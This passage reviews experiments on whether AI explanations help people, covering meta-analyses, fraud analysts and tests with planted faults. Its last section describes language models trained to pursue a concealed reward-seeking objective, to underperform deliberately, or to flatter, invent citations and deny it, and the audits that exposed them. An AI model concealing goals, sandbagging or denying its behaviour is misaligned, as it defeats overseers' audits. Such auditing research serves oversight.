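Fok and Weld also criticise the usual measure of overreliance because it depends on luck. Suppose two loan applicants are identical and the AI predicts that both will repay, but only one does. By the usual definition, accepting the AI's advice was right for one applicant and wrong for the other. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether the person relied on whichever was more likely to be right, their own judgment or the AI's, given what the person could know. This is fairer to the person but harder to score, because researchers must estimate how likely the person and the AI each were to be right in each case.

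People can even rely on an AI perfectly and still have poor accuracy. In another of their examples, an AI that classifies images into 1,000 categories is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations make it obvious when it is right. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, accepts the AI's correct answers and classifies the rest herself, reaching 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%. Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, does the same and reaches 55%. Both rely on the AI correctly, so the 27-point difference comes entirely from their own skill.

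### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into an average effect. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found that people performed better with an explained AI than alone, but found no effect of explanations compared with showing people only the AI's predictions. According to Rogha (2023), in *Explain To Decide*, this was based on 44 studies from just nine papers. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), a single experiment with the same three groups, had also found that predictions tended to help and that explanations added no specific benefit.

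Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that reported the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

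The same three researchers have since built a system of AI agents that finds new papers, extracts their results and updates the analysis on a schedule. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the system's results for generative AI, which produces text or images. The studies it covers hardly overlap with those in the earlier analysis.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
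| Results included | 370, from 106 experiments | 1,955, from 420 papers |
| Pair compared with the person alone | g = 0.64 | g = 0.53 |
| Pair compared with the better of the two | g = −0.23 | g = −0.35 (171 results) |
| Explanations | No significant difference | Larger gains over the person alone (p = 0.002) |

Both analyses found that, as in the invented example, people do better with AI help, but the pair does worse than the better of the two would alone. Few of the newer experiments could have detected this shortfall, since only about 9% of the results came with a measurement of the AI alone.

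The 2024 analysis also found that people and AI together tended to beat either alone when people were the stronger partner (g = 0.46), but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one earlier study. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. On photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. They suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

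Because explanations made no significant difference, Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers give them less attention, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. The analysis compared experiments that included explanations with others that did not, and those experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. An experiment that randomly assigns people to see explanations or not, as Bansal's did, is a better test of their effect. A few kinds of explanation can also help even when the average shows no significant effect, and Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few studies to detect such cases.

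The positive result in 2026 has the same weakness in the other direction. Vaccaro and colleagues label it exploratory and do not claim that explanations caused the larger gains. The gains are also relative to the person working alone, and explanations can produce such gains by making people accept more answers from a stronger AI. The pipeline adds some uncertainty because the team checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, although a second AI agent mostly agreed with the first.

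Haag's meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), with 4,589 participants, describes existing findings as inconsistent, with some studies reporting improvements and others negligible or negative effects.

### Advice from language models

A language model can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, so its explanations might make overreliance worse. Several experiments from 2026 support this. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations of varying persuasiveness appeared to increase how often people followed an AI's predictions, without meaningfully improving accuracy. Persuasive explanations also made people slower and their response times less predictable.

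*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) is closer to a test of Fok and Weld's theory. Participants judged whether an AI's answers about a document were correct. Some had only the document, some also had passages that a search program had retrieved from it, and some had an explanation written by a language model. Both kinds of help made people faster, but those with explanations relied more on the AI's answers and were worse at detecting wrong ones. The retrieved passages were a good compromise for simple questions, but for complex ones people may have been more accurate when sent to the whole document.

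People may also check the evidence less when an explanation summarizes it, even if the evidence is on the screen. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gave participants eight claims to check, each with an AI's verdict, the AI's level of certainty and two source documents. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) later reported that participants relied on the documents to validate the AI's claims but used them less when they had written explanations.

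The clearest result in favour of written explanations comes from LSAT questions, the task on which Bansal and colleagues had found no benefit. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), the AI alone was 60% accurate. People who saw only its predictions scored 48.5%, those who saw its probabilities 47%, and those who saw explanations by experts 55.5%. With explanations by a language model, people scored 72.5%. They agreed with 89.2% of the AI's correct answers and found the right answer in 47.5% of the cases where it was wrong, which accounts for the total:

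0.60 × 0.892 + 0.40 × 0.475 = 0.725

Here, explanations increased both agreement with correct answers and recovery from wrong ones, as in the last row of the invented table. This result fits poorly with Fok and Weld's classification of written arguments about LSAT questions as not allowing verification. The arguments may have been clear enough for readers to find the flaw, or they may have taught people how to approach the question. The reported statistics suggest only about 80 to 90 participants across the four groups, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Complementary performance also requires the pair to beat unaided people, not just the AI. Bansal's pilot participants scored 67% on LSAT questions without help, but those were different questions and may have been easier or harder.

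Other positive results involve older kinds of AI. According to *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that showing similar examples improved overall performance on two tasks, while feature attributions did not. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports that in a manufacturing task, the median error rate of workers who saw heatmaps was one fifth that of workers whose AI gave no explanation. The participants were experts doing realistic work, unlike those in most of the other experiments. A heatmap that directs an expert to the right place may be a form of verification, because the expert can then look there and judge whether the AI is right.

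People and language models can also perform better together than either does alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), which did not test explanations, people who made stock decisions with a language model's advice scored 0.534 on average, compared with 0.484 for the better of the person and the model working separately. Both had recommendations from the same conventional planning program. The gain was about 10%, but the study does not show whether the model's reasons contributed anything beyond its recommendations.

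### Null results and understanding

To use an explanation to make a better decision, a person has to understand why the AI gave its answer, recognise that the reason is a bad one in this case, and know or work out the right answer. Failure at any of these steps produces the same null result, so experiments in which accuracy did not improve do not show that people misunderstood the explanations.

In the apartment experiments, people who could see the simple formula understood it well enough to predict the model's price, but they were no better at catching its mistakes. In Bansal's study, explanations clearly affected people's decisions, but the benefit when the AI was right and the harm when it was wrong roughly cancelled out. Some people probably ignored the explanations, since only about 5% of those whose comments the team analysed mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning. We can't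 tell from total accuracy whether someone ignored the explanations or read every highlight, understood it and found it convincing.

Better accuracy does not prove that people understand the AI. In a maze task, someone who sees the AI's highlighted path go through a wall knows that the answer is wrong, but has learned nothing about how the AI searches mazes or when it will fail next. Researchers have to measure understanding separately, for example with forward simulation, in which participants predict the AI's answers. If participants can do this but their decisions do not improve, a clearer explanation of the same kind is unlikely to help, and the designers would do better to give people a way to check the answer. Fok and Weld limit their claim to individual decisions for a similar reason, and accept that an explanation that does not improve those decisions may still help a developer find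 faults in the model.

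## Testing explanations on fraud analysts' real work

Most of the decision experiments described so far used paid volunteers or simplified tasks. Fraud detection allows a more realistic test. When someone places an order with a large online shop, a model estimates the risk that the buyer is using a stolen card. The shop automatically accepts low-risk orders and refuses high-risk ones, and fraud analysts review the rest. Researchers at Feedzai, a financial technology company, twice tested whether explanations of the model's score help with this review, the second time with a team from Carnegie Mellon University. In both tests, the same three professional analysts judged real purchases from the same retailer, but the two teams reached different conclusions.

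### Accuracy on a balanced sample

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave the analysts information in three stages. The analysts first saw only the details of each purchase, such as the addresses and the card's history, then also the model's score, and finally an explanation of the score as well. The explanations came from three feature-attribution methods: LIME, SHAP (which divides a prediction among the features using rules from game theory) and TreeInterpreter (which works only on models built from decision trees). Each explanation listed the six features with the largest contributions, in red if they raised the estimated risk and green if they lowered it.

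The researchers chose the purchases so that half were fraudulent.

| What analysts saw | Purchases | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Legitimate purchases blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Details and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| The same, with LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| The same, with TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
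| The same, with SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

With the score, analysts were about 15 seconds faster, but their accuracy fell to barely better than a coin toss. This drop was significant only because the researchers used a 10% threshold instead of the usual 5% (p = 0.08). Explanations seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy, but even at the 10% threshold, none of the three methods differed significantly from the score alone.

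### Counting the money

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, repeated the work in a setting closer to the analysts' normal job. They kept the real fraud rate of 15% among reviewed purchases and used 500 purchases per condition. Analysts could also escalate a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague, as they can at work.

The team also replaced accuracy as the main measure, because a shop loses more from some mistakes than from others. Their Percent Dollar Regret is the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose. With the weights they chose, it is

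regret = (0.8 × B + 3 × F) / (4 × L)

where B is the value of legitimate purchases that the analyst blocks, F is the value of fraudulent ones that the analyst approves, and L is the value of all the legitimate purchases. The 4 counts each sale once and adds three times its value for the customer's future business. Blocking a good customer carries an assumed 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the future business, which gives 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8. Approving fraud costs three times the purchase, to cover lost goods, fees and the risk of attracting more fraud.

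Suppose two analysts review the same ten purchases of $100 each, two of which are fraudulent, and each analyst makes eight correct decisions. The first blocks one good customer and misses one fraud, for a regret of (80 + 300) / 3,200, or about 12%. The second blocks two good customers but catches both frauds, for a regret of 160 / 3,200, or 5%.

| What analysts saw | Regret | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Escalated | Average time |
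|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 s |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 s |
| The same, with SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 s |
| The same, with TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 s |
| The same, with LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 s |
| The same, with random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 s |
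| The same, with irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 s |

This time, the score made analysts significantly more accurate. They blocked fewer good customers but did not catch more fraud, so the money lost hardly changed. Explanations did not significantly change regret or accuracy compared with the score alone, but SHAP and TreeInterpreter made analysts significantly slower.

Accuracy is a poor measure of performance when fraud is rare. Approving every purchase would have been correct about 85% of the time, which is better than the analysts managed in any condition. But it would have lost about 13% of possible revenue, if fraudulent and legitimate purchases had the same average value.

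The last two rows are placebo conditions. The irrelevant features included whether the price contained a 4. Analysts recognised that these explanations were poor and rated the available information much lower, but their regret was about the same as with real explanations. Real explanations did raise the share of decisions analysts said they were sure of, from 24% with the score alone to between 27% and 36%.

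The time results depend partly on how Amarasinghe and colleagues treated escalated purchases. They assumed that the senior colleague always decides correctly and added ten minutes for each escalation. Analysts escalated less often with the score, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds it saved. Escalation time accounts for only about 6 of the 16 seconds by which SHAP slowed analysts down.

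The evidence that explanations save no money is also weaker than the evidence that they take time. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts SHAP's effect on regret between a reduction of about two points and an increase of three or four. The study could have missed a two-point reduction, which would be more than a fifth of the loss.

### Why the conclusions differed

Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain in accuracy from explanations was not statistically significant, but Amarasinghe and colleagues later described that gain as significant. Neither team found that explanations made decisions significantly more accurate than the score alone. Their results differ more on the effect of the score itself, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in the earlier study and raised it by almost 6 in the later one.

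The rate of fraud in the sample explains part of the difference, because overall accuracy is the average of accuracy on fraudulent and legitimate purchases, weighted by how common each kind is. If only 15% of the purchases in the earlier study had been fraudulent, and the analysts had judged each kind as accurately as they did, they would have been 77% accurate with the purchase details alone and 78% to 80% accurate with explanations. Using a balanced sample was therefore enough to make explanations look worse than no AI help.

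The same calculation gives 72% for the score alone, which is still the lowest figure, so the reweighting does not explain why the score was harmful in one study and helpful in the other. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the artificial sample also affected the analysts' judgement, since people who expect mostly honest customers may do badly when half are fraudsters. Being able to escalate doubtful cases may also have mattered, as may chance, because the earlier comparison used only 200 purchases per condition. The team made these changes together, so the results cannot show how much each contributed. An experiment that varied only the fraud rate would directly test the suggestion about the artificial sample.

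Changing the measure had a clearer effect. The score made analysts' decisions more accurate, but when decisions were judged by money, it mainly helped analysts make similar decisions faster. Amarasinghe and colleagues chose the weights for their measure after the experiment, using sales records and the analysts' advice, so they could have chosen weights that favoured a result. However, they also tried a range of other weights, and none produced a significant difference in regret between conditions.

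### What three experts can show

With only three analysts, neither team could give explanations to one group and withhold them from another, so they assigned purchases to conditions at random. Every analyst worked through the stages in the same order, so some of their speedup with the score could be due to practice. Practice should also have made them faster by the time explanations appeared, so it cannot easily explain why they slowed down. In interviews, however, the team learned that some analysts had probably checked the listed features more carefully than they would at work.

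Decisions by the same person tend to resemble one another, and an analysis that ignores this can mistake one analyst's habits for an effect of the explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore fitted a model of roughly this form:

time = the analyst's usual time + effect of the condition + effect of the purchase's value + random variation

SHAP still added about 16 seconds. But this model assumes that an explanation slows every analyst by the same amount. Suppose it instead slows the three analysts by 5, 15 and 25 seconds (invented numbers). The average is 15 seconds, but with only three people, the 95% confidence interval for the average slowdown among analysts in general runs from about −10 to 40 seconds. If the same three analysts reviewed thousands more purchases, we could measure each one's slowdown more precisely, but that would barely narrow the interval.

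Amarasinghe and colleagues reply that these three were all the analysts available for this deployment. This is a good answer for deciding what to show those three people, but a much weaker one for deciding what to show analysts at another company or new recruits, who might benefit more from explanations. The results also cover only one retailer and mostly purchases about which the model was unsure. The retailer's system accepted 82% of purchases automatically because of their low scores, and nobody tested explanations on those.

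Even this experiment differed from the analysts' real job. They reviewed fewer purchases than usual, under less stress, and without the regular feedback that might have taught them to use the explanations better. They also said that their managers' priorities change with the client and the season, so no single formula for regret would always match their goals.

### Saving the experts for last

Realistic studies take experts' time. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) points out that the analysts had to leave their normal work to take part. A team with many candidate explanations therefore needs a way to choose which ones to show the experts.

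Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed doing this in steps. Researchers would first work with the intended users to define a specific use. "Debugging a model" is too broad, but finding out whether a model recognises tennis rackets by the people holding them is specific enough to test. The paper compares explanation methods to medical instruments such as X-rays, which are good for finding broken bones but aren't expected to reveal a patient's general health.

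The researchers then choose candidate methods and check that something simpler, which in the fraud studies was the model's score, would not be enough. Next, they run the less expensive tests, including computed scores for faithfulness and experiments with lay participants on simplified tasks. These are two of the three levels of testing that Doshi-Velez and Kim described. Researchers test only the methods that pass with real users. Chen and colleagues warn against ruling out methods with much confidence on the basis of a faithfulness score until someone has linked that score to success at the intended use.

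### A simulated user

The same research group added another cheap test that uses the real task but no people. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) trains a separate program for each explanation method. Each program receives what a participant would see, such as a purchase, a score and an explanation, and learns from solved examples to answer the question a participant would be asked. The researchers then test the programs on new cases and rank the explanation methods by the programs' accuracy. The programs are ordinary machine-learning models, not language models imitating participants. The test measures whether the information on the screen is enough to work out the answer.

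Chen and colleagues compared the program with people on three questions. For forward simulation, they used Hase and Bansal's earlier results. The other two questions were whether raising a particular feature would raise the model's prediction, and whether someone had filled gaps in the model's training data with average values. For each of these, they recruited 80 people through Mechanical Turk, 20 for each version, who practised on 15 cases and then answered 15 more. The methods included Anchors, which gives a rule that is nearly always enough to produce the prediction, and a GAM, a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature.

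| Question | Explanation | Program correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will the model predict? | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| | None | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| Would raising a feature raise the prediction? | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| | None | 55.6% | 48.6% |
| | GAM | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| Did someone fill gaps with averages? | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
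| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | None (predictions only) | 67.3% | 40.7% |

For the first two questions, the table shows programs trained on 16 examples, about as many as people saw. The programs' results fall in the same order as people's throughout, but only the large gaps are reliable. When Chen and colleagues trained the programs for the second question on 1,000 examples, LIME stayed far ahead while the other three changed order.

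The agreement on forward simulation is also less impressive than it looks, because the program had an easier task than the people did. The program received the explanation for every test case, while Hase and Bansal hid the explanations from people during their test.

The new experiments are better evidence. LIME helped both the program and people with the second question but not the third, where SHAP and the GAM were better. No method was best for every question, and the simulated test identified which ones suited each. It also showed that ten cases or fewer were too few to detect the filled gaps reliably, so the researchers showed people plots of 1,000 cases.

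Nevertheless, the program can learn to use an explanation that people misread. A reader could easily assume that a positive SHAP value means raising the feature will raise the prediction, which is not what it means. The program does not start with that assumption, because it learns how to use the values from solved examples. A high score for the program therefore shows only that the explanation contains usable information, not that people can use it.

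Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, tried the method on the fraud task. Their programs had a regret of 7.1% with TreeInterpreter, 8.1% with SHAP, 10.3% with LIME and 9.7% with the score alone. These differences were not significant. The analysts' results had not differed significantly either, so Martin and colleagues take this as support for the method.

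This is weak support, since a test with too few cases tends to find no significant differences. The rankings also matched poorly, because the analysts lost least with the score alone, which came third for the programs. LIME came last for both, but each condition used different purchases, and LIME's may have been harder. The fraud model by itself had a regret of 16.4% on LIME's purchases and 10.2% on TreeInterpreter's. The programs were also no better than the model's original score at predicting which purchases the analysts would call fraudulent.

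Martin and colleagues also used the programs to look for new designs. Removing the purchase details and leaving only the score and explanation made little difference with TreeInterpreter, which suggested that analysts might work faster from a shorter screen. But the researchers learned from interviews with analysts that all the features can seem about equally important when a purchase is legitimate. A screen with only six features might therefore feel unnatural, and the team did not test it with analysts.

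### Highlighting the text that matches

After the fraud study, the Carnegie Mellon group began its next project with an inexpensive experiment. Academic conferences have to find suitable reviewers for each paper. Software scores how similar a paper is to each reviewer's past work, and an organiser makes the final choice. In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied what else would help the organiser. They used a stand-in task, in which 271 online participants read a short summary and chose which of three news articles it described.

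Every group saw the similarity scores, and all but one also saw highlights in the articles. SHAP highlighted the words that had affected the score, and a summarising program highlighted three key sentences. The team designed the other two methods for this task. Both highlighted the sentences most similar to each sentence in the summary, judged by wording in one method and by meaning in the other, along with any phrases that matched exactly.

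On the 12 difficult questions, participants with scores alone were right 46.6% of the time. Accuracy fell to 35.2% with SHAP and 36.7% with the summarising program, and rose to 58.6% with the method that compared meaning. That method also cut the average time from 41.7 to 32.9 seconds. The team had preregistered the accuracy comparisons, and all four kinds of highlighting differed significantly from scores alone. Most participants in every group said the highlights were helpful, including those whose accuracy had fallen.

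SHAP's poor results are unsurprising, because the article with the highest similarity score was the right one in only a third of the difficult questions, so SHAP was usually explaining a misleading score. Matching text helped people compare the documents directly, whatever the model had concluded. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that people need help checking an answer more than they need to know how the AI reached it.

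The task also favoured the winning methods. Where several articles fitted a summary, the researchers added a detail found only in the correct one, and the highlights were meant to help people find such details. Greenberg and Buxton would have called the experiment an existence proof. A good reviewer may share few sentences with a paper, and several reviewers may be equally suitable. No conference organisers took part, and Chen and Talwalkar describe the experiment as a step towards more realistic tests.

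### Testing the parts separately

When an explanation fails with real users, a single test of the whole system cannot show why. The fraud analysts may have needed different information, or the same information in a better layout. One analyst suggested putting everything important in a single window to avoid scrolling. Others wanted to know how accurate similar explanations had been in the past.

Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, propose testing the parts of an explanation system separately before testing them together, as software engineers do with programs. The parts are the algorithm that extracts information from a model, the chart or text that presents it, and the way a person receives it or asks for more. Computed checks can show whether the algorithm's output is correct, and user studies can show whether people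 understand the presentation. An explanation needs both, since it is dangerous if it is clear but wrong and wasted effort if people can't understand it.

Jesus and colleagues found that LIME's explanations used only 34 of the 111 available features. One feature appeared in about 90% of them, compared with 45% for the most common feature in TreeInterpreter's explanations. Explanations that hardly change from one purchase to the next are unlikely to help an analyst tell the purchases apart, and a program could have detected this repetition before any analyst saw an explanation.

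Sokol and Vogt also think that testing by parts would make some user studies unnecessary. In their view, a new algorithm for producing counterfactual explanations would need only computed checks, because people have already tested that type of explanation thoroughly. New types of explanation and new ways of presenting them would still need user studies. But computed checks alone could not support a claim that a new algorithm's explanations will help fraud analysts, because Sokol and Vogt accept that results with users often do not carry over from one setting to another. Feature attributions were already among the most heavily tested explanations when the analysts saw them, and the earlier results did not predict that they would slow the analysts down.

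## Planting a fault in a model and asking people to find it

While fraud analysts use explanations to judge individual purchases, developers and auditors use them to find faults in the model itself. Their success is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of a real model's faults. Researchers therefore plant a fault, either by training a model on doctored data or by training it to behave in an unwanted way. They confirm that the model has the fault, then ask people to find it. Because the researchers know the right answer, they can count how many people reach it.

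The test needs two comparisons, though few studies have included both. Some people should search without the explanation tool, because a wrong prediction or an odd column of data may be enough to reveal the fault. Some should also examine a model with no planted fault, because a tool that makes people suspicious of every model would otherwise seem to work well.

### Data scientists and six common problems

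In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Six worked with a generalized additive model (GAM) and five with charts of SHAP values. The researchers had interviewed six data scientists about problems they meet at work, and built those problems into the exercise.

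| Problem | What the researchers did | Noticed by, of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Replaced the age of 10% of high earners with the average, 38 | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels | 1 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice, in two forms | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Sorted weekly working hours into arbitrary groups | 3 |
| Outdated data | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 |
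| Too few cases | Asked how to improve the model after seeing 20 of its mistakes | 8 |

Most participants noticed the last two problems, which were not faults in the data and which an experienced person could recognise without any tool. The other four were planted in the data, and participants noticed them in 11 of 44 chances. The test was also lenient, because each question named the feature concerned and any sign of confusion or suspicion in the answer counted as noticing.

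Participants still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One didn't know why being 38 had the largest positive effect on income, but decided that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". Others trusted the tools because they were popular. When Chen and colleagues later asked people directly about missing values filled with averages, most answers based on SHAP were correct. The tasks differed in other ways, but people probably find it easier to check for a specific fault than to notice it unprompted.

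Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw the real charts. The rest saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared the most important. The rearranged charts made people less confident in the model, but no less willing to deploy it and no more likely to voice suspicions. About two thirds of all participants rated the model ready for deployment. More experienced participants were more cautious.

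Only 5.6% of participants accurately described the score axis on the chart for a single prediction, and 1.9% did so for each of the other two charts. The marking was strict, since repeating the axis title did not count as accurate, but about half of the participants showed no understanding at all.

Kaur and colleagues concluded that data scientists over-trust these tools. Their study gives good evidence that people trusted charts they did not understand, but every participant had a tool, so it cannot show that the charts caused the trust. Scrambling the charts did not change participants' willingness to deploy the model, so they may have relied on something else, such as the performance figures some of them mentioned.

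### Irrelevant backgrounds and wrong labels

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted several faults in image classifiers. To plant one of these, reliance on an irrelevant cue, they trained a network on pictures in which birds always appeared against the sky and dogs always appeared in a bamboo forest. The network then distinguished sky from bamboo 97% of the time in pictures with no animal, which confirmed the fault. Heatmaps from this network correctly highlighted the background.

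Another fault was mislabelled data. The researchers swapped the labels of 10% of the training pictures, so that some dogs were labelled as birds. They compared heatmaps for the same picture from a network that had learned the right label and one that had learned the wrong label, and the two heatmaps looked much alike. A heatmap shows which parts of a picture influenced the network's output, and the dog can be the most influential part whichever label the network has learned for it.

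The team then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw pictures, predicted breeds and one of three kinds of heatmap, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
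| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

These median ratings make the heatmaps look most useful for finding wrong labels, the fault they could not reveal. This is because participants, by their own account, rejected the model trained on wrong labels mainly because its predictions were wrong. They also relied on predictions to reject a network whose top layer the researchers had scrambled, as in the randomization test for heatmaps. If the researchers had recorded only the ratings, they could have credited the heatmaps with what people had learned from the predicted breed names.

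For the model that relied on the background, most participants said the heatmap did not highlight what they expected. With two of the three kinds of heatmap, participants rated this model two points lower than the healthy one, so those heatmaps probably helped. But opinions varied widely, and some people still recommended the model. No group saw the predictions without heatmaps, so it is unclear how much the heatmaps contributed.

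### When nobody says what to look for

A highlighted patch of sky is easy to notice if every picture has one, but in practice a developer may not know that a cue exists and may examine only pictures without it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this situation with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures of a single class, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty.

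To confirm that a model relied on the cue, they took pictures that it had placed in other classes and added the cue:

spurious score = share of these pictures that the model now places in the cue's class

They called a model faulty if the score was above 0.85 and healthy if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

When a hand X-ray included the tag, the faulty model's heatmaps highlighted it, but the healthy model's often did too. The researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. The gradient heatmaps scored 0.65 for the faulty model and 0.56 for the healthy one. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could easily conclude that a healthy model was faulty. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed when a model relied on the blur.

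Heatmaps could not highlight the tag on X-rays that lacked it. Most methods still produced rather different heatmaps for the faulty and healthy models, but a developer with only one model has no healthy copy to compare it with.

The study also included 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. The researchers told only some of them about possible irrelevant cues. Besides SmoothGrad heatmaps, the study tested TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user defines, and a method that lists the most influential training pictures. The table gives the median rating, from 1 (definitely would not recommend the model) to 5 (definitely would).

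| Explanation | Healthy model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Healthy model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew about the cues and used TCAV tended to reject the faulty model. This fits how TCAV works, because a user has to think of the hospital tag before testing whether the model depends on it. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that none of the methods worked for people who had not been told about the cues.

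The ratings are a little more encouraging. Without explanations, uninformed participants rated the faulty model as highly as the healthy one. SmoothGrad and TCAV each lowered the faulty model's median rating by a point, to 3, and the paper marks both drops as statistically significant. But 3 is a neutral rating, and an undecided tester might not stop a release. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing types of explanation on this task.

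### A language model with a hidden objective

The participants in these studies spent a short time with charts or pictures chosen for them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability can spend far longer on one model and choose their own methods. Many of them judge their findings by the standards of natural science. With planted faults, they can also test whether their tools help them find something known to be there.

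In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to seek high ratings from its reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

The teams could use several techniques. One was the sparse autoencoder, a program that splits a network's internal activity into many separate features, each ideally with one recognisable meaning. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting which features were active. Other techniques, such as having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, needed no access to the model's internals. A model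 that has learned to hide something when answering may reveal it when writing in another role.

The result shows that people can find a hidden objective without knowing in advance what it is, whereas participants in the heatmap study mostly failed to find an irrelevant cue this way. With three successes in four attempts, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%, so the result is weak evidence of how often people would succeed.

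Results from four teams are even weaker evidence about a single tool. Suppose the three successful teams had all used a tool that the unsuccessful team had not. Even if the tool made no difference, there would be a one-in-four chance that the team without it was the one that failed. Teams also differ in skill and use several tools together, so a team that found the objective with one tool might have found it with another. All four teams investigated the same model, so a tool that helped them find its hidden objective may not help find a different one.

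The exercise is hard to repeat because people who know the answer cannot take part again. Taylor and colleagues (2025) later ran a game with human teams, using models that deliberately underperform in tests. Sheshadri and colleagues report that questioning these models without access to their internals was not enough to identify them.

### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

To get more attempts, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with invented documents that described it. They then trained every model not to admit its behaviour, again in two ways, one of which worked better.

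The investigator could always chat with the model and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another language model counted the attempt as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 attempts per model for each tool.

| Available in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text outside the chat format, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
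| Writing the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Changing internal activity to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

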